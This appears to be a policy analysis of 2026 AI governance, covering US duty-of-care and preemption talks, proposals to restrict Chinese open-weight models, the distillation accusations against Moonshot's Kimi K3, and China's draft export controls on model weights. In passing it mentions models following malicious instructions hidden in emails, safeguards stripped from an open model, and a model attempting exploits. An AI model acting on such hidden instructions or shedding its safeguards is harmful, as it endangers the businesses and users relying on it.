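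The senators didn't publish the bill's text, so it isn't known whether they would have exempted open weights. As reported, the bill would cover models based on their capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models that capable, and all three keep their best models closed. Without an exemption, an open-weight developer that caught up with these companies would have the same duties and would probably find them harder to meet.

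An official with the power to block releases may well be more cautious when unsure about an open model, because the decision can be made only once. With a closed model, the official can allow the release and change course if something goes wrong. The duty of care would raise the same difficulty as SB 1047, because an open-weight developer would have to rely almost entirely on what it did before publication to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

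Overriding state law would do little to offset this. An open-weight developer would exchange its fairly light duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act for a heavier federal one. Small open-source projects might gain more if the override also covered rules like California's labelling requirements for AI-generated content, but its reported terms don't make clear which laws it would cover. In June, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

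The administration also wants a single national policy, as it announced in its December executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But a president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so a general override of those laws needs an act of Congress. Supporters of safety rules can offer to support the override in return for the duty of care.

The senators had not reached a deal by the autumn. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate bill the most likely route to action that year but described disputes over how far it should go. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that the senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections. The talks do not appear to have produced a bill since, and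 any bill that the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse when its term ends in early January.

The elections changed the prospects for a new attempt. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, says members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but the president prefers lighter regulation and can veto their bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but doesn't expect the differences between state laws to disappear.

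## Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States

The White House was leaving open models out of its review, partly to help American ones compete. Meanwhile, officials were discussing whether American companies should use Chinese open models, and considered a ban, sanctions, purchasing limits and compulsory disclosure. By early December 2026, these proposals had not produced a federal rule against ordinary businesses using Chinese models.

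### Kimi K3 and the reaction in Washington

Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Because the weights were public, American companies could run it on servers in the United States without sending their customers' data to China.

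In April, two House committees began investigating the national security risks of American companies using Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of 20 July, says that after K3, administration officials looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, such as purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also studied putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List the year before.

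The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models found to use stolen American intellectual property. He also hinted at pressure on companies that use them. "You can't use counterfeit goods," he said, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and using Nvidia chips that Chinese companies are barred from buying.

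The threatened measures would have worked differently. The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Listing Moonshot would have made it harder for the company to buy American products, but a company that downloads K3 isn't exporting anything. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its weights. Treasury sanctions could go further, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Even then, a user might argue that published weights fall under the exception for "informational materials".

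### Proposals and adopted measures

The administration had taken neither step by the autumn. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story of 18 November, reports that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. They were instead considering requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The chip controls, including November's rule on remote use, limit the hardware Chinese developers can use for training but do not restrict Americans' use of their models.

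Congress has focused on government purchasing. On 1 October, two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the bill would also cover software built on those models. Agencies would have to remove such software from their systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

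The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains a similar restriction for the Defense Department. Its section 1651 names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and several other Chinese companies, and also covers "derivative models" made from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the House had passed its own version but only a committee had approved the Senate's. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was ready on 8 December but had not yet become law. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described another bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks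 of Chinese ones.

The House investigation ended in November with a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and most of its AI activity runs on American ones.

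The committees' 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that records which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). No recommendation is binding unless Congress or an agency adopts it.

### The distillation accusations

Kratsios accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to covert distillation. The July industry letter makes much the same distinction, so the dispute is mainly about what Moonshot did and how much that contributed to K3's ability.

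Anthropic had made similar accusations in February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to copy its models on an "industrial scale". In his July post, Kratsios said that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) adds that Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment. The House committees later wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

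Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that several AI researchers doubted the accusation, pointing to a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. These innovations make it harder to say that K3 is good because Moonshot copied Fable, but they don't disprove the accusation, since a company can design a better model and also train it on a competitor's answers.

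The dates are another reason for caution. Fable 5 was open to the public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access before it was promoting K3 at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Training a large model takes months, so Fable's answers probably contributed only to the last stages of K3's training. They could still have mattered, because developers do much of the work on reasoning and programming in those stages. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models for much longer.

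Anthropic described its defences in October. According to Zhou, the company said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and reduced the number of reasoning tokens that distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, and are especially useful for training another model. If the reduction was that large, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many queries to collect the same number of tokens. Anthropic also said that its detection system wrongly flagged fewer than one case in a thousand, but admitted that the defences cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers.

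These numbers come from Anthropic, which holds the logs and has a commercial interest in the outcome. They cover distillation attempts in general and don't establish what K3 was trained on, which only Moonshot knows. To find out, an outside investigator would need Moonshot's training records and Anthropic's logs of suspicious account activity.

Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't obviously justify restricting open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) observes that the alleged wrongs were fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, and a developer could commit both and still keep its model closed. Publishing the weights does make the consequences larger, because everyone who downloads the model receives whatever the developer took. But a rule against fraudulent accounts would address the fraud directly. According to Axios, supporters of open models also warned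 that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on independently developed models.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also signed later. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its position on 27 July.

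The signatories first argue that open weights have economic benefits. Open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and they let a company use a cheap model for easy work and an expensive one for hard work. Competition among developers and hosting companies lowers prices. Customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. Anthropic agrees with nearly all of this, though it says more cautiously that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". It calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

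The two sides also agree that a developer loses control of its weights by publishing them, but they part over what follows from this.

On security, the signatories argue that attackers have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Open models give these tools to many more teams. The signatories add that closed models can also fail, and that if a few of them run everything, each is a single point of failure. Outside researchers can also study an open model and develop safeguards for it. The signatories conclude that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety.

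Anthropic objects that an open release also helps attackers, and is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Its main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Wider access to the same model wouldn't remove that difference in speed.

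The signatories' case is stronger for computer security, where a defender can often fix a flaw soon after finding it. Defenders could use closed models, which are usually more capable, but a hospital may be unwilling to send sensitive data to another company, and the June order against Fable 5 showed that defenders can lose hosted access overnight. On the other side, the House committees cite breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Neither example shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The answer probably varies by field, with biology the clearest case against the signatories' claim.

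Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The signatories also support evaluation, but they don't ask the government to require it, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Under that standard, the first demonstration of harm could come after an open model is published, when the developer can't withdraw the weights. Testing before release avoids this problem, but it may also block a useful model because of a harm that would never have happened.

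The signatories and Anthropic disagree less about distillation than the public argument suggested. The signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Anthropic says it does too. Anthropic is more alarmed about who benefits, because it thinks distillation helps an authoritarian state get around chip controls.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (CNAS, 2026) notes that the letter doesn't mention China. Its signatories oppose prohibiting open weights as such, but a company could sign it and still support a ban limited to Chinese models. Anthropic rejected such a ban. It argued that its greatest worry, a Chinese government with stronger AI than America's, doesn't depend on whether American companies use Chinese models, and that the most dangerous model might be a secret one built for the Chinese military. It also argued that a ban wouldn't stop misuse,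 because people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

That argument leaves out one of the House committees' concerns, that a model might harm the legitimate business using it, for instance by writing insecure code or following malicious instructions hidden in an email. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found significant security weaknesses. A ban would reduce this risk, but a company could also reduce it by testing the model and limiting what it can do.

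### Commercial interests and regulatory capture

Both sides stand to make money from the policies they favour. Nvidia, AMD and Dell sell hardware that runs open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that want to avoid paying for expensive closed models, and DoorDash, one of the later signatories, uses Chinese models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free alternative is good enough. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim.

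OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and has also released open-weight ones. It signed the letter about a week after its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," saying they discourage investment in frontier models.

In July, David Sacks and others accused closed developers of seeking regulatory capture. The charge could be true even if the developers are sincere, because a company may believe a danger is real and still prefer the remedy that costs it least. Mandatory testing could be such a remedy for Anthropic, which already employs people to test its models, while a smaller open-weight competitor might have to hire them.

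Some of Anthropic's positions do not fit this account well. It opposed the ban, the measure that would have protected it most directly, and it wanted to exempt start-ups and academic models from testing. It also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies, while OpenAI endorsed a milder one. However, a company of Anthropic's size can afford a test every six months, and all three measures it supports would also weaken its Chinese competitors.

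It is probably impossible to determine the motives behind these proposals, and policymakers don't need to. A test that detects models that could help someone make a virus is useful whoever proposed it, while a rule that requires expensive paperwork with little connection to danger is bad even if its supporters mean well. A company's interest in the outcome is a better reason for doubt when its claim rests on evidence that only it can see, as with Anthropic's distillation figures and hosting companies' assurances that the Chinese models on their servers are secure.

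### Four remedies and their costs

The proposals differ a good deal in whom they would burden, and a measure aimed at Chinese developers can cost American companies more.

| Remedy | Who would bear most of the cost | Who would probably gain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | American companies that use or host Chinese models | American developers, open and closed | Discussed, not adopted |
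| Limits on government purchasing | Contractors and software firms that build on Chinese models | American developers that sell to government | Bills in Congress |
| Testing of all capable models | Frontier developers, especially those that publish weights | Developers below the threshold | No federal duty |
| Safe harbour for American open releases | Closed developers that accept the terms, and open-weight start-ups competing with them | Companies that use or host American open models | A think tank's proposal |

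A ban on business use would cost Moonshot or Alibaba little immediate revenue. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report. The American companies would have to replace models they had customised, which the committees say can take months, and might then pay more for a closed one. Researchers would also suffer if the ban extended to them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

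The committees' best argument for acting early is the history of Huawei. American carriers bought its cheap network equipment despite warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees fear that companies will become just as dependent on Chinese models, and that these will be harder to trace because anyone can modify and rename them. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a company can keep running the version it has if Moonshot raises its prices or Beijing stops future releases, and nobody in China could switch off that copy. The company would still depend on China for improvements, which matters a lot in a field that changes every few months.

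A ban would also be difficult to enforce, and Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) whether a government could implement one at all. Officials could order Hugging Face and the large cloud companies to stop distributing Chinese models, but they could not easily find a copy on a company's own server or a model that a start-up had quietly built from one.

Purchasing limits are narrower, and the government has good reason to be careful about the software in its own systems, but the limits would also affect private companies with government contracts. For example, an American firm that sells accounting software with a Qwen-based assistant would lose its federal customers under the FIREWALL Act unless it changed the model. Keeping a separate version for the government might cost more than dropping Qwen entirely. The rule on derivative models would make compliance harder,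 because the firm might not know that a supplier had trained its model on a Chinese model's outputs. The proposed bill of materials would help honest suppliers disclose this. Both bills would also apply to closed Chinese models, but American companies mostly use the open ones.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favours testing all capable models, which would treat countries and types of release equally, at least on paper. An American law can't make Moonshot, in Beijing, submit a model for testing before publishing it, and Anthropic admits that testing would need to be global, with China's participation. The United States could instead forbid American hosts and retailers to offer untested models. That would ban any model whose developer refused to cooperate, unless officials tested it themselves, which CAISI could do by downloading the weights. Testing after publication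 would protect Airbnb's customers but wouldn't stop attackers from using the model, because they would already have it.

CNAS combines several of these ideas. It wants the government to gather evidence about Chinese models and directly limit their developers' access to chips and American models, and it rejects both a ban and inaction. This approach would put more of the burden on the Chinese companies than a ban on use would, but it would do little about models they have already published.

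The Manhattan Institute proposes to replace Chinese models by offering better American ones. Leading American laboratories want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Without it, competitors that agree on which customers to refuse could be accused of collusion. Under the proposal, laboratories that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan around the next American release instead of starting with Qwen or DeepSeek.

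The trade makes some sense because a safe harbour would make it easier for companies to cooperate against distillation. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt defences like its own, since distillers will otherwise move to the least protected service. But a laboratory would accept only if the protection were worth more than the sales it would lose to its own free models, and companies can already share some security information without a safe harbour. The institute's plan might also hurt smaller American open-weight developers such as Reflection and Arcee, which would have to compete with free models from OpenAI and Google. The plan also gives the government little leverage if the laboratories decline.

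The chairmen of the two House committees asked President Trump to support American open-weight developers directly by giving them access to federal computing resources and having agencies use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Taxpayers would pay for this support, and no company would have to give up a model it already uses.

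### The First Amendment and a licence to publish

A law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights could be challenged as a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. The strength of the challenge would depend partly on whether weights count as speech. Limits on purchasing mostly avoid this problem.

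Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect model weights, because their main function is to instruct a machine. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads billions of weights for what they express. An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. A law restricting them would then have to pass the strictest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights and outputs may have some protection but denies that this makes safety laws unconstitutional in general.

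Rozenshtein seems closer to the truth about the weights themselves, since publishing them mainly gives people a working tool. But a licensing law may still violate the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think that the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they conclude that restricting an open release would be a prior restraint. These views could both be right, because a release usually includes code and documentation, which have a better claim to protection.

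Moonshot can't rely on the First Amendment for what it publishes from Beijing, but Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. A ban on downloading Moonshot's Kimi K3 would look somewhat similar, particularly if officials justified it by the political views in its output.

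The government would probably cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' personal data. That reasoning applies better to a Chinese company's hosted service than to open weights, because a model running on Airbnb's American servers needn't send anything to China. A ban based on insecure code or dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend, and a ban limited to business uses would affect less expression than one covering everyone.

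The protections that Vagle wants in any licensing system might resemble those the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to stop a film and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment. The same rules for open weights would limit how long officials could delay a release and require them to show that the model was dangerous. One option in the Senate talks would put the burden on developers instead, because the Commerce Secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

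## China's draft export controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026, while Washington was debating whether Americans should use Chinese weights, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls that would treat publishing the weights of a very large model as an export. The developer would need a licence, which officials promise to grant almost automatically. Foreigners could still use the model through an API without a licence.

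### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. The Ministry of Commerce explained in July 2025 that companies can't export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence to export those listed as restricted. For anything outside the catalogue, they only have to register the contract.

The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. The official text, Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, lists 23 of them as AI. These cover large models, agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The others are in solar power and biomedicine.

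The prohibited AI technologies include tools that generate malicious code and keep altering it. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, they also include high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government affairs, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, and AI that helps people find security flaws in software are only restricted.

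The entry that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models. Rong reports that this technology is restricted if a model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the ten best in the world

California and New York use the same compute threshold, but the parameter threshold will probably affect Chinese developers sooner. Suppose a developer enlarged DeepSeek-V3 to 2 trillion parameters, still used 5.5% of them for each token, and trained it on the same 14.8 trillion tokens. About 110 billion parameters would be active at a time, so training would take:

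6 × (110 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 9.8 × 10^24 operations

That is a tenth of the draft's compute threshold and slightly below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The model would still be restricted because of its size.

The ranking condition is harder to plan for than the size threshold. A developer can know a model's parameter count before training starts, but whether the model ranks in the top ten depends on what competitors release and who does the ranking. Rong's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten even though its 1.6 trillion parameters put it below the size threshold.

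### Whether publishing weights is an export

The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Rong therefore expects no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although the last two exceed 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but the exclusion doesn't cover it because it is closed.

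The main text of the announcement doesn't mention new releases, but a Commerce Ministry spokesperson addressed them the same day, in answers that Xinhua, the state news agency, also reported. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the "technology exports" that would qualify for automatic licences and other simplified procedures, so that companies could "basically" export as soon as they applied. Publishing the weights of a restricted model is therefore an export, and the developer needs a licence that officials intend to issue without much review. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, also reports that past releases are exempt and future ones can get automatic licences. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) is slightly more cautious, saying that open-source exports "could qualify".

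An automatic licence places little burden on a developer if it really is automatic. But the developer still has to apply, which tells the ministry about the release in advance and gives officials a chance to object. Officials could also make the control much stricter later, without changing any threshold, by removing open-source releases from the list of simplified cases.

The draft's effect on models in the prohibited category is less clear. Companies can't export prohibited technology, so a model trained on core data presumably couldn't get an automatic licence. The ban on malicious-code tools is harder to interpret, because capable general-purpose models can also write malicious code. The ban is probably aimed at specialised tools, but if officials applied it to general-purpose models with strong hacking skills, it could stop the open releases that other countries worry about most.

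"Open source" also needs a definition. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Moonshot and Alibaba seek a share of revenue from outside companies that host their models. The EU would probably not call a model with such terms open-source. Rong assumes that China would, and the announcement supports this by mentioning other routes into the public domain. But the exclusion covers only what a developer has made public, so Moonshot might still need a licence to sell a foreign company the unpublished methods it used to train K3.

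### One model and five ways to supply it

If a developer in Hangzhou finished a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, and used no core or important data, the draft would restrict the model because of its size. The developer wouldn't need to calculate its training compute or wait for a ranking. If the final catalogue matches the draft, the rules would depend on how the developer supplies the model abroad.

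| What the developer does | Is it a controlled export? | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No | None |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | No | None |
| Runs the full model on its own cloud servers abroad | Yes | Automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a private copy in a foreign customer's data centre | Yes | Ordinary licence |

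A bank in Frankfurt could therefore start using the model through the API on the day it launched. If the bank wanted its own copy, to keep its customers' data in-house, the developer would need an ordinary licence to supply one. But if the developer published the weights under an automatic licence, the bank could download them for free, because they would then be in the public domain and outside the controls. Publishing the weights would be easier than selling a copy to one foreign customer, as is already the case under American export law.

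The American order of June 2026 did almost the opposite. It blocked foreigners from hosted access to two closed models, under a body of law that exempts published weights.

The draft favours closed developers that sell hosted access, who would need no licence. Open-weight developers would have to apply but could expect approval. The heaviest burden would fall on developers that keep their weights secret and supply private copies to foreign companies or governments. These developers may get some relief if their customers are in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. The spokesperson promised further help with exports needed for cooperation among its members. An open release can't favour particular countries this way.

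The exemption for hosted access makes commercial sense for China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that the exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials gain more oversight of technology transfers. It does less for security, because a hacker in another country could still use a restricted model through its API, although the developer could monitor the account and close it. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when exempting hosted access, so prohibited models might not qualify.

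### The registration rule and the draft's status

A separate registration rule took effect on 16 October, before anyone had commented on the draft. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on a Commerce Ministry website before exporting any of the listed technologies. Exports already under way count too. The announcement gives four cases in which a company must register:

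- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign
- the ministry specifically tells it to register

Companies have to register, but the announcement does not require them to wait for approval. They must give details of the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the deal's expected value. The third case may be partly a response to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese authorities blocked its sale to Meta in April.

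It is unclear whether an open release needs registration. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, so it arguably fits the second case. But the form seems designed for a sale, and someone uploading weights for anyone to download can't name a recipient or give a price. The spokesperson left companies to decide whether the rule covers them. A cautious developer would probably ask the ministry first, and the ministry can always require registration under the fourth case.

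The rule didn't stop open releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported within a week that anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.3, a new model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). It isn't publicly known whether Zhipu registered the release or whether the model met any of the thresholds.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals on 2 November, and the ministries have given no date for the final catalogue. Until it takes effect, a Chinese developer may have to register a release but does not need a licence under the new AI entries.

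### The summer consultations and the three tiers

The draft followed months of discussion with the industry. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) summarises a 7 July Reuters report that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss restrictions on both open-weight and closed models. The officials also discussed treating theft or leaks of model technology as a national security offence. Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance attended. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models.

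OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a narrower proposal to limit foreigners' downloads of weights while letting them keep using Chinese models as a service. The October draft also distinguishes weights from hosted access, but it restricts weights much less than the July reports suggested. The companies may have persuaded officials to soften it. The spokesperson said the ministries had listened to leading firms beforehand, but this doesn't show what the firms asked for.

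Chinese legal scholars had already been discussing how to divide models into tiers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May, at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology affecting national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public.

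The catalogue already divided technologies into prohibited, restricted and free before Chen spoke, so the October draft's three levels don't show that it adopted Chen's scheme, which also has three. Chen would also require a security assessment for frontier models, while the ministries would grant them an automatic licence. If officials later replaced that licence with a real assessment, China would have something close to Chen's middle tier.

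Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that developers could not publish, including those whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Such a list targets dangerous capabilities more directly than a parameter count does.

### Filing duties inside China

Export controls are separate from the rules for AI services inside China. The main domestic regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

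The measures place these duties on the company that controls the service, whether the model is open or closed. A company that runs a public chatbot on a downloaded copy of Qwen therefore has duties of its own, even though Alibaba trained the model. A developer that only uploaded weights would largely avoid them, and wouldn't have to monitor copies it can't see. In practice, the distinction makes little difference to DeepSeek or Moonshot, because both also run chatbots in China and have to comply for those.

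However, Chinese rules affect models before release. Webster observes that the regulatory framework extends from training data to the finished online service, and that developers build some political discipline into the weights. A Chinese model downloaded abroad may therefore still reflect Chinese content rules, although further training can change this.

### Is Beijing closing its models?

Some observers saw the October draft as the start of a retreat from open weights. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, an American think tank, wrote that it signalled "a potential shift" in China's long support for them. The concern is reasonable because the draft would require a licence to publish a very large model, and officials could later make that licence harder to get.

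Official statements suggest that China does not intend to end open releases. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source, and People's Daily Online carried an article celebrating Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model. The Commerce Ministry presented simplified licensing as support for open source. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson calling the revision "a routine part of technology trade management". Governments sometimes call significant changes routine, but an automatic licence would be an unlikely way to end open releases.

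Webster had warned in August against both confident readings. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster concluded that the government wanted both openness and control but hadn't decided how to balance them. He expected officials to curb releases only when risks they couldn't reduce by other means outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. The draft fits this view well, because it would let officials intervene without requiring them to.

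Webster doubts that the danger of dissidents using open models will change Chinese leaders' minds, since China already monitors its internet closely and a top model needs expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible reason for them to reconsider. A joint American and British government analysis rated the best Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Evidence that a model could help create a pathogen might also alarm leaders. Even then, they could require developers to remove dangerous training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning publication.

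Webster adds that Chinese models have been roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so Chinese officials can expect American companies to run into new dangers first. That may make the officials comfortable with open releases for now, but their tolerance could end fairly suddenly if Chinese models catch up. The draft's top-ten condition would give them notice before a developer released the weights of such a model.

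Cheung and Wang give strategic reasons for China to keep publishing model weights. Doing so lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, and it spreads Chinese technology in developing countries. They also argue that Chinese banks and government bodies need weights they can run offline on sensitive data. This argument is weaker, because a developer could supply the weights to those customers privately without publishing them abroad.

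A company may also keep a model closed for its own reasons. Webster thinks Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model mainly because the company has a large cloud business. Licensing could make such decisions harder to interpret. If officials quietly discourage a company from applying for a license, there will be no record of a refusal, and outsiders won't be able to distinguish the result from a commercial choice to sell only hosted access.

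## Investment in open-weight and closed developers in the United States and Europe

American and European developers also have commercial reasons to keep their weights private. In November 2026 Anthropic, a closed developer, held the largest initial public offering on record. Mistral and Reflection, which specialise in open weights, are each worth about a sixtieth as much as Anthropic. Revenue and the economics of open weights explain this gap better than regulation does.

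### Anthropic's share offering

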